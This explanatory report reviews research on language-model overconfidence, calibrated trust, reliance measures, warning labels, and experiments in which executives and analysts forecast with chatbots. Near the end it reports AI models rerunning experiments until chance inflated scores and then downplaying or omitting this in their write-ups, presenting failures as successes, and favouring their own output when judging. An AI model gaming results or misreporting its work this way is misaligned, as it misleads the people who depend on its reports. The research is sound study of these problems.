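# Overconfident AI Output in Professional Work, and Whether Warning Labels Help People Trust It to the Right Degree

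## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea for autopilots and industrial control rooms, long before lawyers, financial managers, consultants and clinicians began asking chatbots questions. Those chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their answers often sound equally fluent and confident whether or not they are correct, so the wording may give no sign that an answer contains a hallucination, which is plausible output that is invented or that its supposed source does not support.

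A lawyer who asks an AI tool for authorities to support a motion can paste the reply into the brief, look up the cases first, or discard the reply and start again. Pasting every reply lets every error through. Checking every reply may take as long as working without AI, and discarding every reply throws away the correct answers, which may be most of them. Organisations that offer AI tools have tried various ways to help users with this choice, and disclosure is the dominant one, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Whether disclosures and warnings help depends on what counts as help, and defining that requires first distinguishing several words that everyday speech treats as synonyms.

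### Confidence, trust and reliance

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model or a person gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and about eighty are right, the confidence is well calibrated. If only sixty are right, the model or person is overconfident by twenty percentage points. Language models show considerable overconfidence. Calibration describes a batch of answers. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser gets one in five answers wrong at 80% confidence, and a reader can't tell from the confidence figure which ones are wrong.

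In *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of the field, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. People can trust or rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

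They also asked how much trust changes when capability changes. Trust has low resolution if it hardly differs between an excellent system and a mediocre one. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function. A lawyer might trust a model to summarise a contract pasted into the chat but distrust it as a source of case law. For a tool that will attempt almost any task, this specificity probably matters more than the overall level of trust.

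People can rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately (0.425) with the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in it. A label that lowers people's trust ratings may therefore have little effect on their decisions.

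The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and using one's own judgment when the AI is wrong. Overreliance means following advice that does not improve one's answer, and underreliance means rejecting advice that would have improved it.

### Biases that confident output may strengthen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an early experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses; the other half had only their instruments. The aided students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action six times. The aided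 students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 in the unaided group. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the correct reading was on the screen.

Two further results from the experiment complicate the usual view that people trust such aids blindly. The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet still made errors by following it. They also gave more correct responses overall than students without the aid, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, so removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but lowered their scores.

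In what researchers call an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a lawyer overlooks a defence that the AI's memo left out. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as filing a citation the AI invented. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier reviews that link automation bias to the effort of checking, with people more likely to trust output too much when it is harder to verify.

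Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has already seen, whether or not it came from an AI. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. An AI's valuation of a company deserves more weight than a random number, so it is sensible to adjust an estimate somewhat towards it. The danger is that people adjust more than its accuracy justifies, and a precise, confident figure may increase that risk.

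Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Peter Wason (1960) asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triples. Most tested only triples that fitted their first guess and announced a wrong rule. The correct rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Language models can reinforce this bias because they tend to agree with whatever the user seems to think, a tendency called sycophancy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Romeo and Conti add that very confident users may rely too much on a model that echoes them and too little on one that could correct them.

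People are also more likely to believe statements that are easy to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and participants judged the legible ones true more often. With language models, the prose itself is easy to read. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability, because models default to confident, fluent text and cannot reliably express uncertainty.

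Algorithm aversion instead leads people to trust a model too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), who named it, let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether their payment would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model err were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. A warning that the AI makes mistakes could therefore make people who already distrust it even less likely to follow its good advice.

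### Doubting, checking and deciding

Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism, verification and reliance, three steps between reading an answer and acting on it that everyday talk of "being careful" lumps together. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, so asking the same chatbot if it is sure does not count. A check counts as verification even if it misses the error, but they distinguish attempts from successes. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

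Any of these can occur without the others. A consultant an hour from a deadline may doubt a market figure but use it anyway. A physician may check an incorrect drug dose against a table, misread the table and keep the error. Someone else may reject a correct answer on a hunch, without checking it.

Experiments mostly measure reliance, the last step in this chain. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning has no effect in such a trial, it is usually unclear whether people ignored the warning, doubted the answer but did not check it, or checked it and missed the error, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

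Labels also differ in how much information they give readers. A general disclaimer has the same text on every answer. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a familiar example, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a longer one that opens "Remember to verify this information". Such a disclaimer cannot show which answers are wrong. It can make people warier of all answers, or it can prompt them to look harder, in which case any improvement in telling good answers from bad comes from their own scrutiny. People also habituate to repeated warnings and stop noticing them.

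An answer-specific signal varies with how likely an answer is to be wrong. It may be a phrase such as "I'm not certain", a percentage, or a highlight on the doubtful words. If the signal is accurate, it can help users tell which answers to doubt. But a high confidence score on a wrong answer does harm that a general disclaimer would not.

Disclosure of AI use is a separate concept, in which a professional tells a client, court or reader that AI helped produce the work. The recipient did not use the system and may never see its output. A judge who learns that a lawyer used AI on a brief knows something about how the lawyer worked, but still doesn't know whether a particular citation exists.

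### The two-stage test

To find out whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it. Someone who ends up with the right answer may have taken it from the AI or known it already. Researchers usually have participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

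Only disagreements count. If the advice matches the first answer, keeping that answer could be reliance on the AI or on oneself, and nobody can tell which. Where the two differ, Bo and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is better than the first answer | Positive reliance on the AI | Negative reliance on oneself (underreliance) |
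| Advice is no better than the first answer | Negative reliance on the AI (overreliance) | Positive reliance on oneself |

Three measures follow from the table. Relative AI reliance, or RLR (the L stands for "LLM", large language model), is the share of helpful advice that people accept. Relative self-reliance, RSR, is the share of unhelpful advice that they reject. The appropriate reliance ratio divides the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the acceptance rate for unhelpful advice:

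appropriate reliance ratio = RLR / (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means people accept good and bad advice equally often, and a ratio above 1 means they accept good advice more often than bad.

Definitions of unhelpful advice differ on cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. Bo and colleagues count switching to the AI's answer as overreliance, because the person gains nothing by it. Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the two rates, leave such cases out and compute self-reliance only where the person's first answer was right.

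When an AI gives a numerical estimate, people often move only part of the way toward it, so measuring their reliance takes a finer scale than accept or reject. Weight of advice is the distance from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from their first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 means they did not move, and 1 means they adopted the advice fully. If an analyst values a firm at $100 million, sees an AI figure of $200 million and settles on $150 million, the weight is 0.5.

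### Why less reliance is not the same as better reliance

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 60, the user on 30 and neither on 10. A user who accepts 90% of the AI's advice, good and bad alike, gets 54 right answers from the AI and keeps 3 of their own, for a total of 57. If a warning cuts acceptance of both good and bad advice to 70%, overreliance falls, but the total also falls to 51, with 42 right answers from the AI and 9 from the user.

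A second user accepts 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. This user gets 75 answers right, 57 by accepting the AI's answer and 18 by relying on their own. Their appropriate reliance ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. The first user's ratio is 1 both before and after the warning, because that user accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate.

If the AI and the user trade places, so that the user is right in 60 disagreements and the AI in 30, the even cut does good:

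| Pattern of acceptance | AI right in 60, user in 30 | AI right in 30, user in 60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all advice | 57 right | 33 right | 1 |
| 70% of all advice | 51 right | 39 right | 1 |
| 95% of right advice, 40% of wrong | 75 right | 64.5 right | 2.4 |

Relying less on all AI advice, whether right or wrong, helps only when the user is more likely than the AI to be right where they disagree. Schemmer and colleagues note that if nobody can detect the AI's errors, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the user on average, and never follow it if it is worse. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared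 with 70% for someone who follows them all.

A warning can increase the number of right answers even if it also leads users to reject some right advice. In the original example, each percentage-point drop in users' acceptance of right advice loses 0.6 right answers, and each point drop in their acceptance of wrong advice gains 0.3. The warning therefore helps only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than two points for every point that acceptance of right advice falls. The better the AI is relative to its user, the higher this ratio has to be.

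The ratio can also be high when someone makes poor use of the advice. A person who accepts 5% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 5 but ends with only about 33 right answers out of 100, because they reject almost all the good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by dividing the shortfall in performance into a loss from relying too much or too little overall and a loss from failing to tell when the AI's judgment is better than one's own.

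Looking at only one of the two rates also misleads. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who saw no explanations rejected 72% of its wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise it. But they also rejected 70% of its right advice. On these averages, they were only about 1.05 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice, because they mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. When the AI highlighted the words that led to its verdict, acceptance of right advice rose from 30% to 39%, while rejection of wrong advice barely changed. The ratio rose to about 1.3, which is modest but more convincing evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

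*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. When most advice is right, accepting advice more often in general is enough to raise the share of appropriate decisions.

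The two-stage test fits professional work better when people can answer before seeing the AI's output, as when a radiologist reads a scan or an analyst writes down a forecast. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that writing one down may anchor people to it. A lawyer looking for a precedent usually asks the AI because they have no answer, so an invented case contradicts nothing they had in mind. Another limitation is that in 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, paid small sums for tasks often outside their expertise. Few trials have tested labels on practising lawyers and financiers, and applying these results to them requires an assumption about whether the professional or the machine is more likely to be right when they disagree.

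## How overconfident language models are, and what this does to users' confidence

When people disagree with an AI's answer, its stated confidence is an obvious clue to whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured how reliable that confidence is. They asked five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions and had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right. They then showed people some of the answers to see how this affected people's own accuracy and confidence.

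### Ten thousand questions with known answers

If a model was trained on the questions in a public test, its confidence partly reflects memory. Sun and colleagues wanted questions that the models had to reason about, so they used a logic program to derive new statements from facts in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. One rule reverses a relation, so that if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. Another chains two facts, so that a thing located in Kyoto is also located in Japan. A third negates a true statement to produce a false one. The researchers checked the relations by hand, kept 476 of them, and had GPT-4o phrase the results as questions beginning "Is it true that".

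Each model had to pick yes or no even if unsure, explain its reasoning and list the facts it had used. It then gave three percentages, one each for the chance that its answer, facts and reasoning were correct. The confidence in the table is the percentage for the answer.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
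| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | 33 |

This is the "20% to 60%" overestimation the paper is known for. GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time, yet its stated confidence was 94%, almost the same as that of o1, which was right twice as often. Stated confidence therefore hardly helps users choose between models.

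Within a single model, stated confidence carries some information about accuracy, but the percentages are misleading. When GPT-4o stated 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 26 points for each ten-point drop in confidence. On that trend, an answer with 90% stated confidence had about a 54% chance of being right. For o1, the corresponding accuracy figures are 86% at 100% confidence and, on its trend, 58% at 90%.

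The researchers also gave people 2,000 of the questions, after checking each one for ambiguity. The 545 online participants in the main analysis got 66% right and estimated their accuracy at 70%, so they were overconfident by only four points. On the same questions, GPT-4o was overconfident by 26 points and o1 by 15. When participants were completely sure, they did no better than the models, getting 81% right. The difference was in the doubtful cases. Participants rated their chance of being right at 50:50 for about a third of their answers, and got 54% of those right.

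Sun and colleagues suggest that a person can notice that a question is about Roman history and remember knowing little about it, whereas a model has no comparable way to detect what its training data lacks. The experiment does not test this conjecture. Its comparison of people and models also slightly favours people, because the payment scheme rewarded them for reporting their true confidence. The questions were general-knowledge puzzles, so the results can't show that lawyers or fund managers are this well calibrated in their own fields.

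### What "amplify" means

In a second experiment, 1,161 participants each answered ten questions and stated their confidence, and could then revise both. One group received no new information before revising. A second group first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the model's answer and its stated confidence.

| What participants saw | Right answers, before → after | Average confidence, before → after | Overconfidence in points, before → after |
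|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| The answer and its stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

"Amplify" in the title means that the average gap between people's confidence and their accuracy widened. People became more accurate, but their confidence rose further than their accuracy did. In the group that saw only the model's answer, more than half of the extra confidence was justified. Adding the model's stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, but it significantly widened the gap.

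When participants had been unsure of an answer, seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. Seeing both the answer and the model's stated confidence raised them by 11.9 and 14.1. Neither measure changed much when participants had started out surer than the median. The researchers measured these changes on the same question, moments later, so the result doesn't show whether people who use AI for months become more overconfident in general.

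The harm also depended on the model's stated confidence. When it was above 90%, seeing the answer alone raised people's accuracy by about ten points and barely changed their overconfidence. When it was between 80% and 90%, seeing the answer alone did not improve accuracy, and overconfidence rose by 13 points. People who saw only the answer had no way to tell the weaker answers from the stronger ones. Those who also saw the percentage did, but "85%" reads as strong support, and their overconfidence rose by 16 points.

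After revising, participants were right about 70% of the time, the same as the three models' average score on these questions. They would have done about as well by copying the model every time. Over the ten rounds, the group that saw the model's confidence also began giving its first answers, before seeing the model's answer, faster than the other groups, which is a sign of reduced effort.

Whether more right answers make up for the extra overconfidence depends on what people do next. In a quiz, only the answer counts, so seeing the language model's answer helps. Sun and colleagues add an economic model in which people also decide how much to stake on being right. Overconfident people stake too much, and their loss can exceed the gain from better answers. Fund managers choosing the size of a position and litigators weighing a settlement offer face this kind of decision, but the study's participants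 were online workers with a few dollars at stake. An experiment in which executives forecast a share price comes closer to professional conditions.

### Why models sound surer than they should

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' errors largely to pretraining, and their tendency to state those errors confidently to post-training.

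Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

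A language model should say "I don't know" when it has no reliable answer, but the usual tests reward guessing instead. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained some hallucination.

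Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. For a model with probability *p* of being right,

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then average −1 by answering and should abstain.

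OpenAI employs three of the four authors on Kalai and colleagues' paper, and its post of the same title (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The usual ranking, by accuracy, puts o4-mini slightly ahead and hides the fact that it made nearly three times as many errors. The paper's wider claim, that such rankings keep models guessing confidently instead of abstaining, is still an argument from incentives, because the researchers did not train models under both scoring rules and compare them.

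Training on human ratings also encourages overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind people favour. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this process as rewarding confident answers whether or not they are correct. Consistent with this, a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

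Chat users never see the probabilities in that chart. Before writing each word, a model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and researchers can read off the probabilities for options A, B, C and D. But the sentence "The answer is B" looks the same whether B had a probability of 99% or 40%. If the model writes a percentage in its reply, that is also generated text, not a readout of these probabilities. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated internally on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So at least some of the information users need exists inside the model but doesn't appear in its answers.

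### Confident wording in five languages

Most people see a chatbot's confidence expressed in words such as "definitely" or "I think", not percentages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied this wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models about 7,500 exam-style multiple-choice questions in each language and told them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' phrases.

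On average, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, with 11% wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. The figure was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's strong wording did indicate higher accuracy in English, where about 19% of all its answers were wrong. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and showed them hard geography questions in both English and their other language. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

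GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, but this didn't make Japanese speakers safer, because they discounted the hedges. The same person was more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because polite Japanese is full of such phrases. A wording that conveys doubt in one language may convey much less in another, which matters to any firm that translates its warnings.

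Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer. The estimates for GPT-4o are 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, and those for the smaller Llama model are 25% and 55%. These are projections that combine error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on geography trivia. They assume that people can't sense which confident answers are wrong, which is reasonable for a question about the capital of Kiribati but less so for specialists reading about their own field. Asking for a phrase expressing certainty in every reply also made the models hedge more than they normally do. Without such instructions, they mostly give plain answers, and earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

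### When the model agrees with its user

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters also prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training can encourage sycophancy as well as confident wording. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such agreement can discourage users from examining their beliefs, but their position paper includes no experiment.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, who had short conversations about political topics with either agreeable chatbots that validated their views or disagreeable ones that challenged them. The agreeable chatbots left people more certain and more extreme, and the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The change in certainty came mainly from the agreeable chatbots' one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation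 more enjoyable. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Political opinions cannot be scored as right or wrong, so greater certainty about them is not overconfidence in the strict sense of confidence exceeding accuracy. But the mechanism would easily carry over to legal or financial work. For example, a lawyer who asks only for cases that support a theory may get only real ones and still become too confident of winning.

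### Rarer errors and better-signalled errors

Average overconfidence can shrink without models getting any better at signaling doubt. In the table above, accuracy rose from 35% for GPT-3.5 to 73% for o1 while stated confidence stayed at about 95%, so the gap narrowed only because o1 made fewer errors. Even if accuracy reached 95%, users would still not know which answers were wrong.

Suppose a law firm asks each of two AI tools 1,000 questions. The first gets 50 wrong and marks none of them as doubtful. The second gets 200 wrong but marks 190 of those as doubtful. The first is more accurate, but a lawyer who checks every marked answer will miss 50 errors with the first tool and about 10 with the second. The second tool takes more time to use, especially if it also marks many correct answers.

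By late 2026 simple errors have become rarer. The business professor Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and judged, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The gap between confidence and accuracy has probably narrowed in that respect. There is much less reason to think that models give better warning of the errors that remain. When the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on long pieces of work, several presented failures as successes, although Epoch AI graded the results and did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

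*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better training method. Neither came close to the human-made method used for comparison. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their working notes showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Little in either write-up was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong.

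Epoch also tried six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who knew nothing about the setup would have read a clear, confident and mistaken conclusion.

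*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again none of the six met its standard for employees. Asking a model to judge its own work is a weak safeguard, even when the model is capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that the more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so. A consultant who asks a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's may get a confident recommendation for the worse one.

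## Executives who forecast a share price with ChatGPT

Users can't look up next month's share price as they could the answer to a quiz question, so they have little to judge an AI's forecast by except how convincing it sounds. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) put about 300 managers and executives in this position and reported the results in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, July 2025).

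### The Nvidia experiment

Participants first saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker whose value had soared with demand for AI. Each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then split them at random. They told one group to consult ChatGPT about the share and not to speak to anyone else, while the other group discussed it in small groups without AI. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. The two groups had started from similar expectations, but Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that their revisions went in opposite directions:

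| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals | more common | less common |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | worse | better |

The researchers used decimals in the forecasts as their measure of overconfidence, reasoning that $141.37 implies more precision than $140. The measure makes some sense, since nobody knows next month's price to the cent, but it is indirect. If ChatGPT's replies contained decimals, an executive who copied a figure from them, or averaged it with their first forecast, would end up with decimals without feeling any surer. A more direct method is to ask people for a range that they are 80% sure will contain the price, then check how often it does.

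### What the experiment can support

Because the researchers assigned executives to the groups at random, it is fairly safe to conclude that consulting ChatGPT instead of colleagues led to higher forecasts. The two groups' average revisions differed by $7.31. About 70% of that difference came from the ChatGPT group raising its forecasts, and the rest came from the peer group lowering its own.

The study had no third group that revised its forecasts alone, so it is hard to say how much the executives would have raised theirs simply by thinking about a rising chart for longer. Sun and colleagues included such a group in their quiz experiment, and its accuracy and confidence barely changed, so ChatGPT probably caused most of the increase here too. The peer group also had the advantage of hearing several opinions while the ChatGPT group heard one, which is separate from whether the advice came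 from people or an AI. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend asking an AI first and then debating its answer with peers, but neither group did this.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on optimism because everyone forecast the same share over the same horizon, so the 300 forecasts are far from 300 independent tests of ChatGPT's advice. Suppose both groups' first forecasts averaged $140. The revised averages would then be $145.11 with ChatGPT and $137.80 with peers. The ChatGPT group's average would be closer to the actual price if the share finished above the midpoint of about $141.46, and the peer group's would be closer if it finished below. In a stronger month for Nvidia, the same behaviour could have made ChatGPT appear to improve executives' forecasts.

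The ChatGPT version in the experiment also had no live market data. Current models can search the news before they answer, so the $5.11 figure is a poor guide to how they would affect a forecast today. The experiment still shows that a chatbot's reply can shift experienced managers' forecasts on a question the chatbot can't reliably answer, but it doesn't establish that AI generally makes executives worse forecasters.

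### Why the forecasts rose

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Its detailed, confident replies may have led executives to trust them more than their own judgment, or given executives an illusion of knowing everything. ChatGPT also lacks the "fear of heights" that can make people cautious after a price has climbed steeply. Colleagues tend to temper each other's bold forecasts because nobody wants to look naive in front of the group. The experiment did not separate these causes.

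Extrapolation has the best independent support. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares' returns tend to reverse, but the models forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their confidence intervals were too narrow, which is overconfidence in the strict sense. According to notes from Princeton (2026) on a talk by Clifton Green, pointing the models to research on human forecasting errors did little to make their forecasts less optimistic.

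The evidence on persuasive detail is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a confidence score made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. But Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found no detectable effect from adding a written rationale to financial advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a performance-based bonus. Participants then saw an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI, with or without a short paragraph explaining it, and could revise their choices.

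About 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over into people's final choices, whether or not they saw the explanation. About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, typically moving about halfway toward the advice. People who received the aggressive portfolio took more risk and had higher expected returns, but their return per unit of risk was no better. Most participants kept much of their own plan, but their risk still depended on which of two AI models had produced the advice. A short paragraph is less persuasive than a conversation, so the study doesn't rule out authority as a cause of the Nvidia result.

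### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

An experiment with one share can't show whether a model is systematically optimistic. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared two models' forecasts for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, with no human forecasters. They told OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to act as professional financial analysts and, without looking anything up online, to forecast each company's share price and earnings for the end of December 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended.

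ChatGPT's price forecasts were higher by 2.4 yuan on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its price errors were 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's (Boing Boing's *Harvard* gives 13%), and its errors for earnings per share were 68% larger.

The cause seems to be missing news. Over the period studied, the average company in the sample had about 27 articles in the Chinese media and fewer than two in the American media, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. When Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of the Chinese news, the difference between their forecasts disappeared. The models also agreed closely about American companies, which were presumably well covered in both models' training data, and about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. If ChatGPT simply had a bias in favor of China, its forecasts for the invented companies should have been more optimistic than the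 other model's.

All these forecasts had the same end date, so the comparison of errors has some of the same weakness as the Nvidia experiment. A strong rally in Chinese shares would have made the more optimistic model look more accurate. The experiment with added news avoids this problem because it compares the models' forecasts with each other, not with the market, but it doesn't show how accurate either model was once it had the news.

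The bias can go either way. ChatGPT was the more pessimistic model where American media had missed mostly good news about a company. An investor who knows only that ChatGPT is unreliable on Chinese shares therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting 12% from every forecast. Supplying local news or asking a second model is more useful. The bias may also affect human forecasts. After ChatGPT's release, US-based analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies than analysts in China, mainly where the gaps in news coverage were largest. Cao and colleagues caution that they can't show AI caused the change.

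### When professionals overuse, resist or benefit from AI

Stock analysts have more expertise than most chatbot users but less time per question. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added a generative AI tool called Mercury to the platform it sells to analysts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other platforms, before and after the launch. After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and came out sooner after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports.

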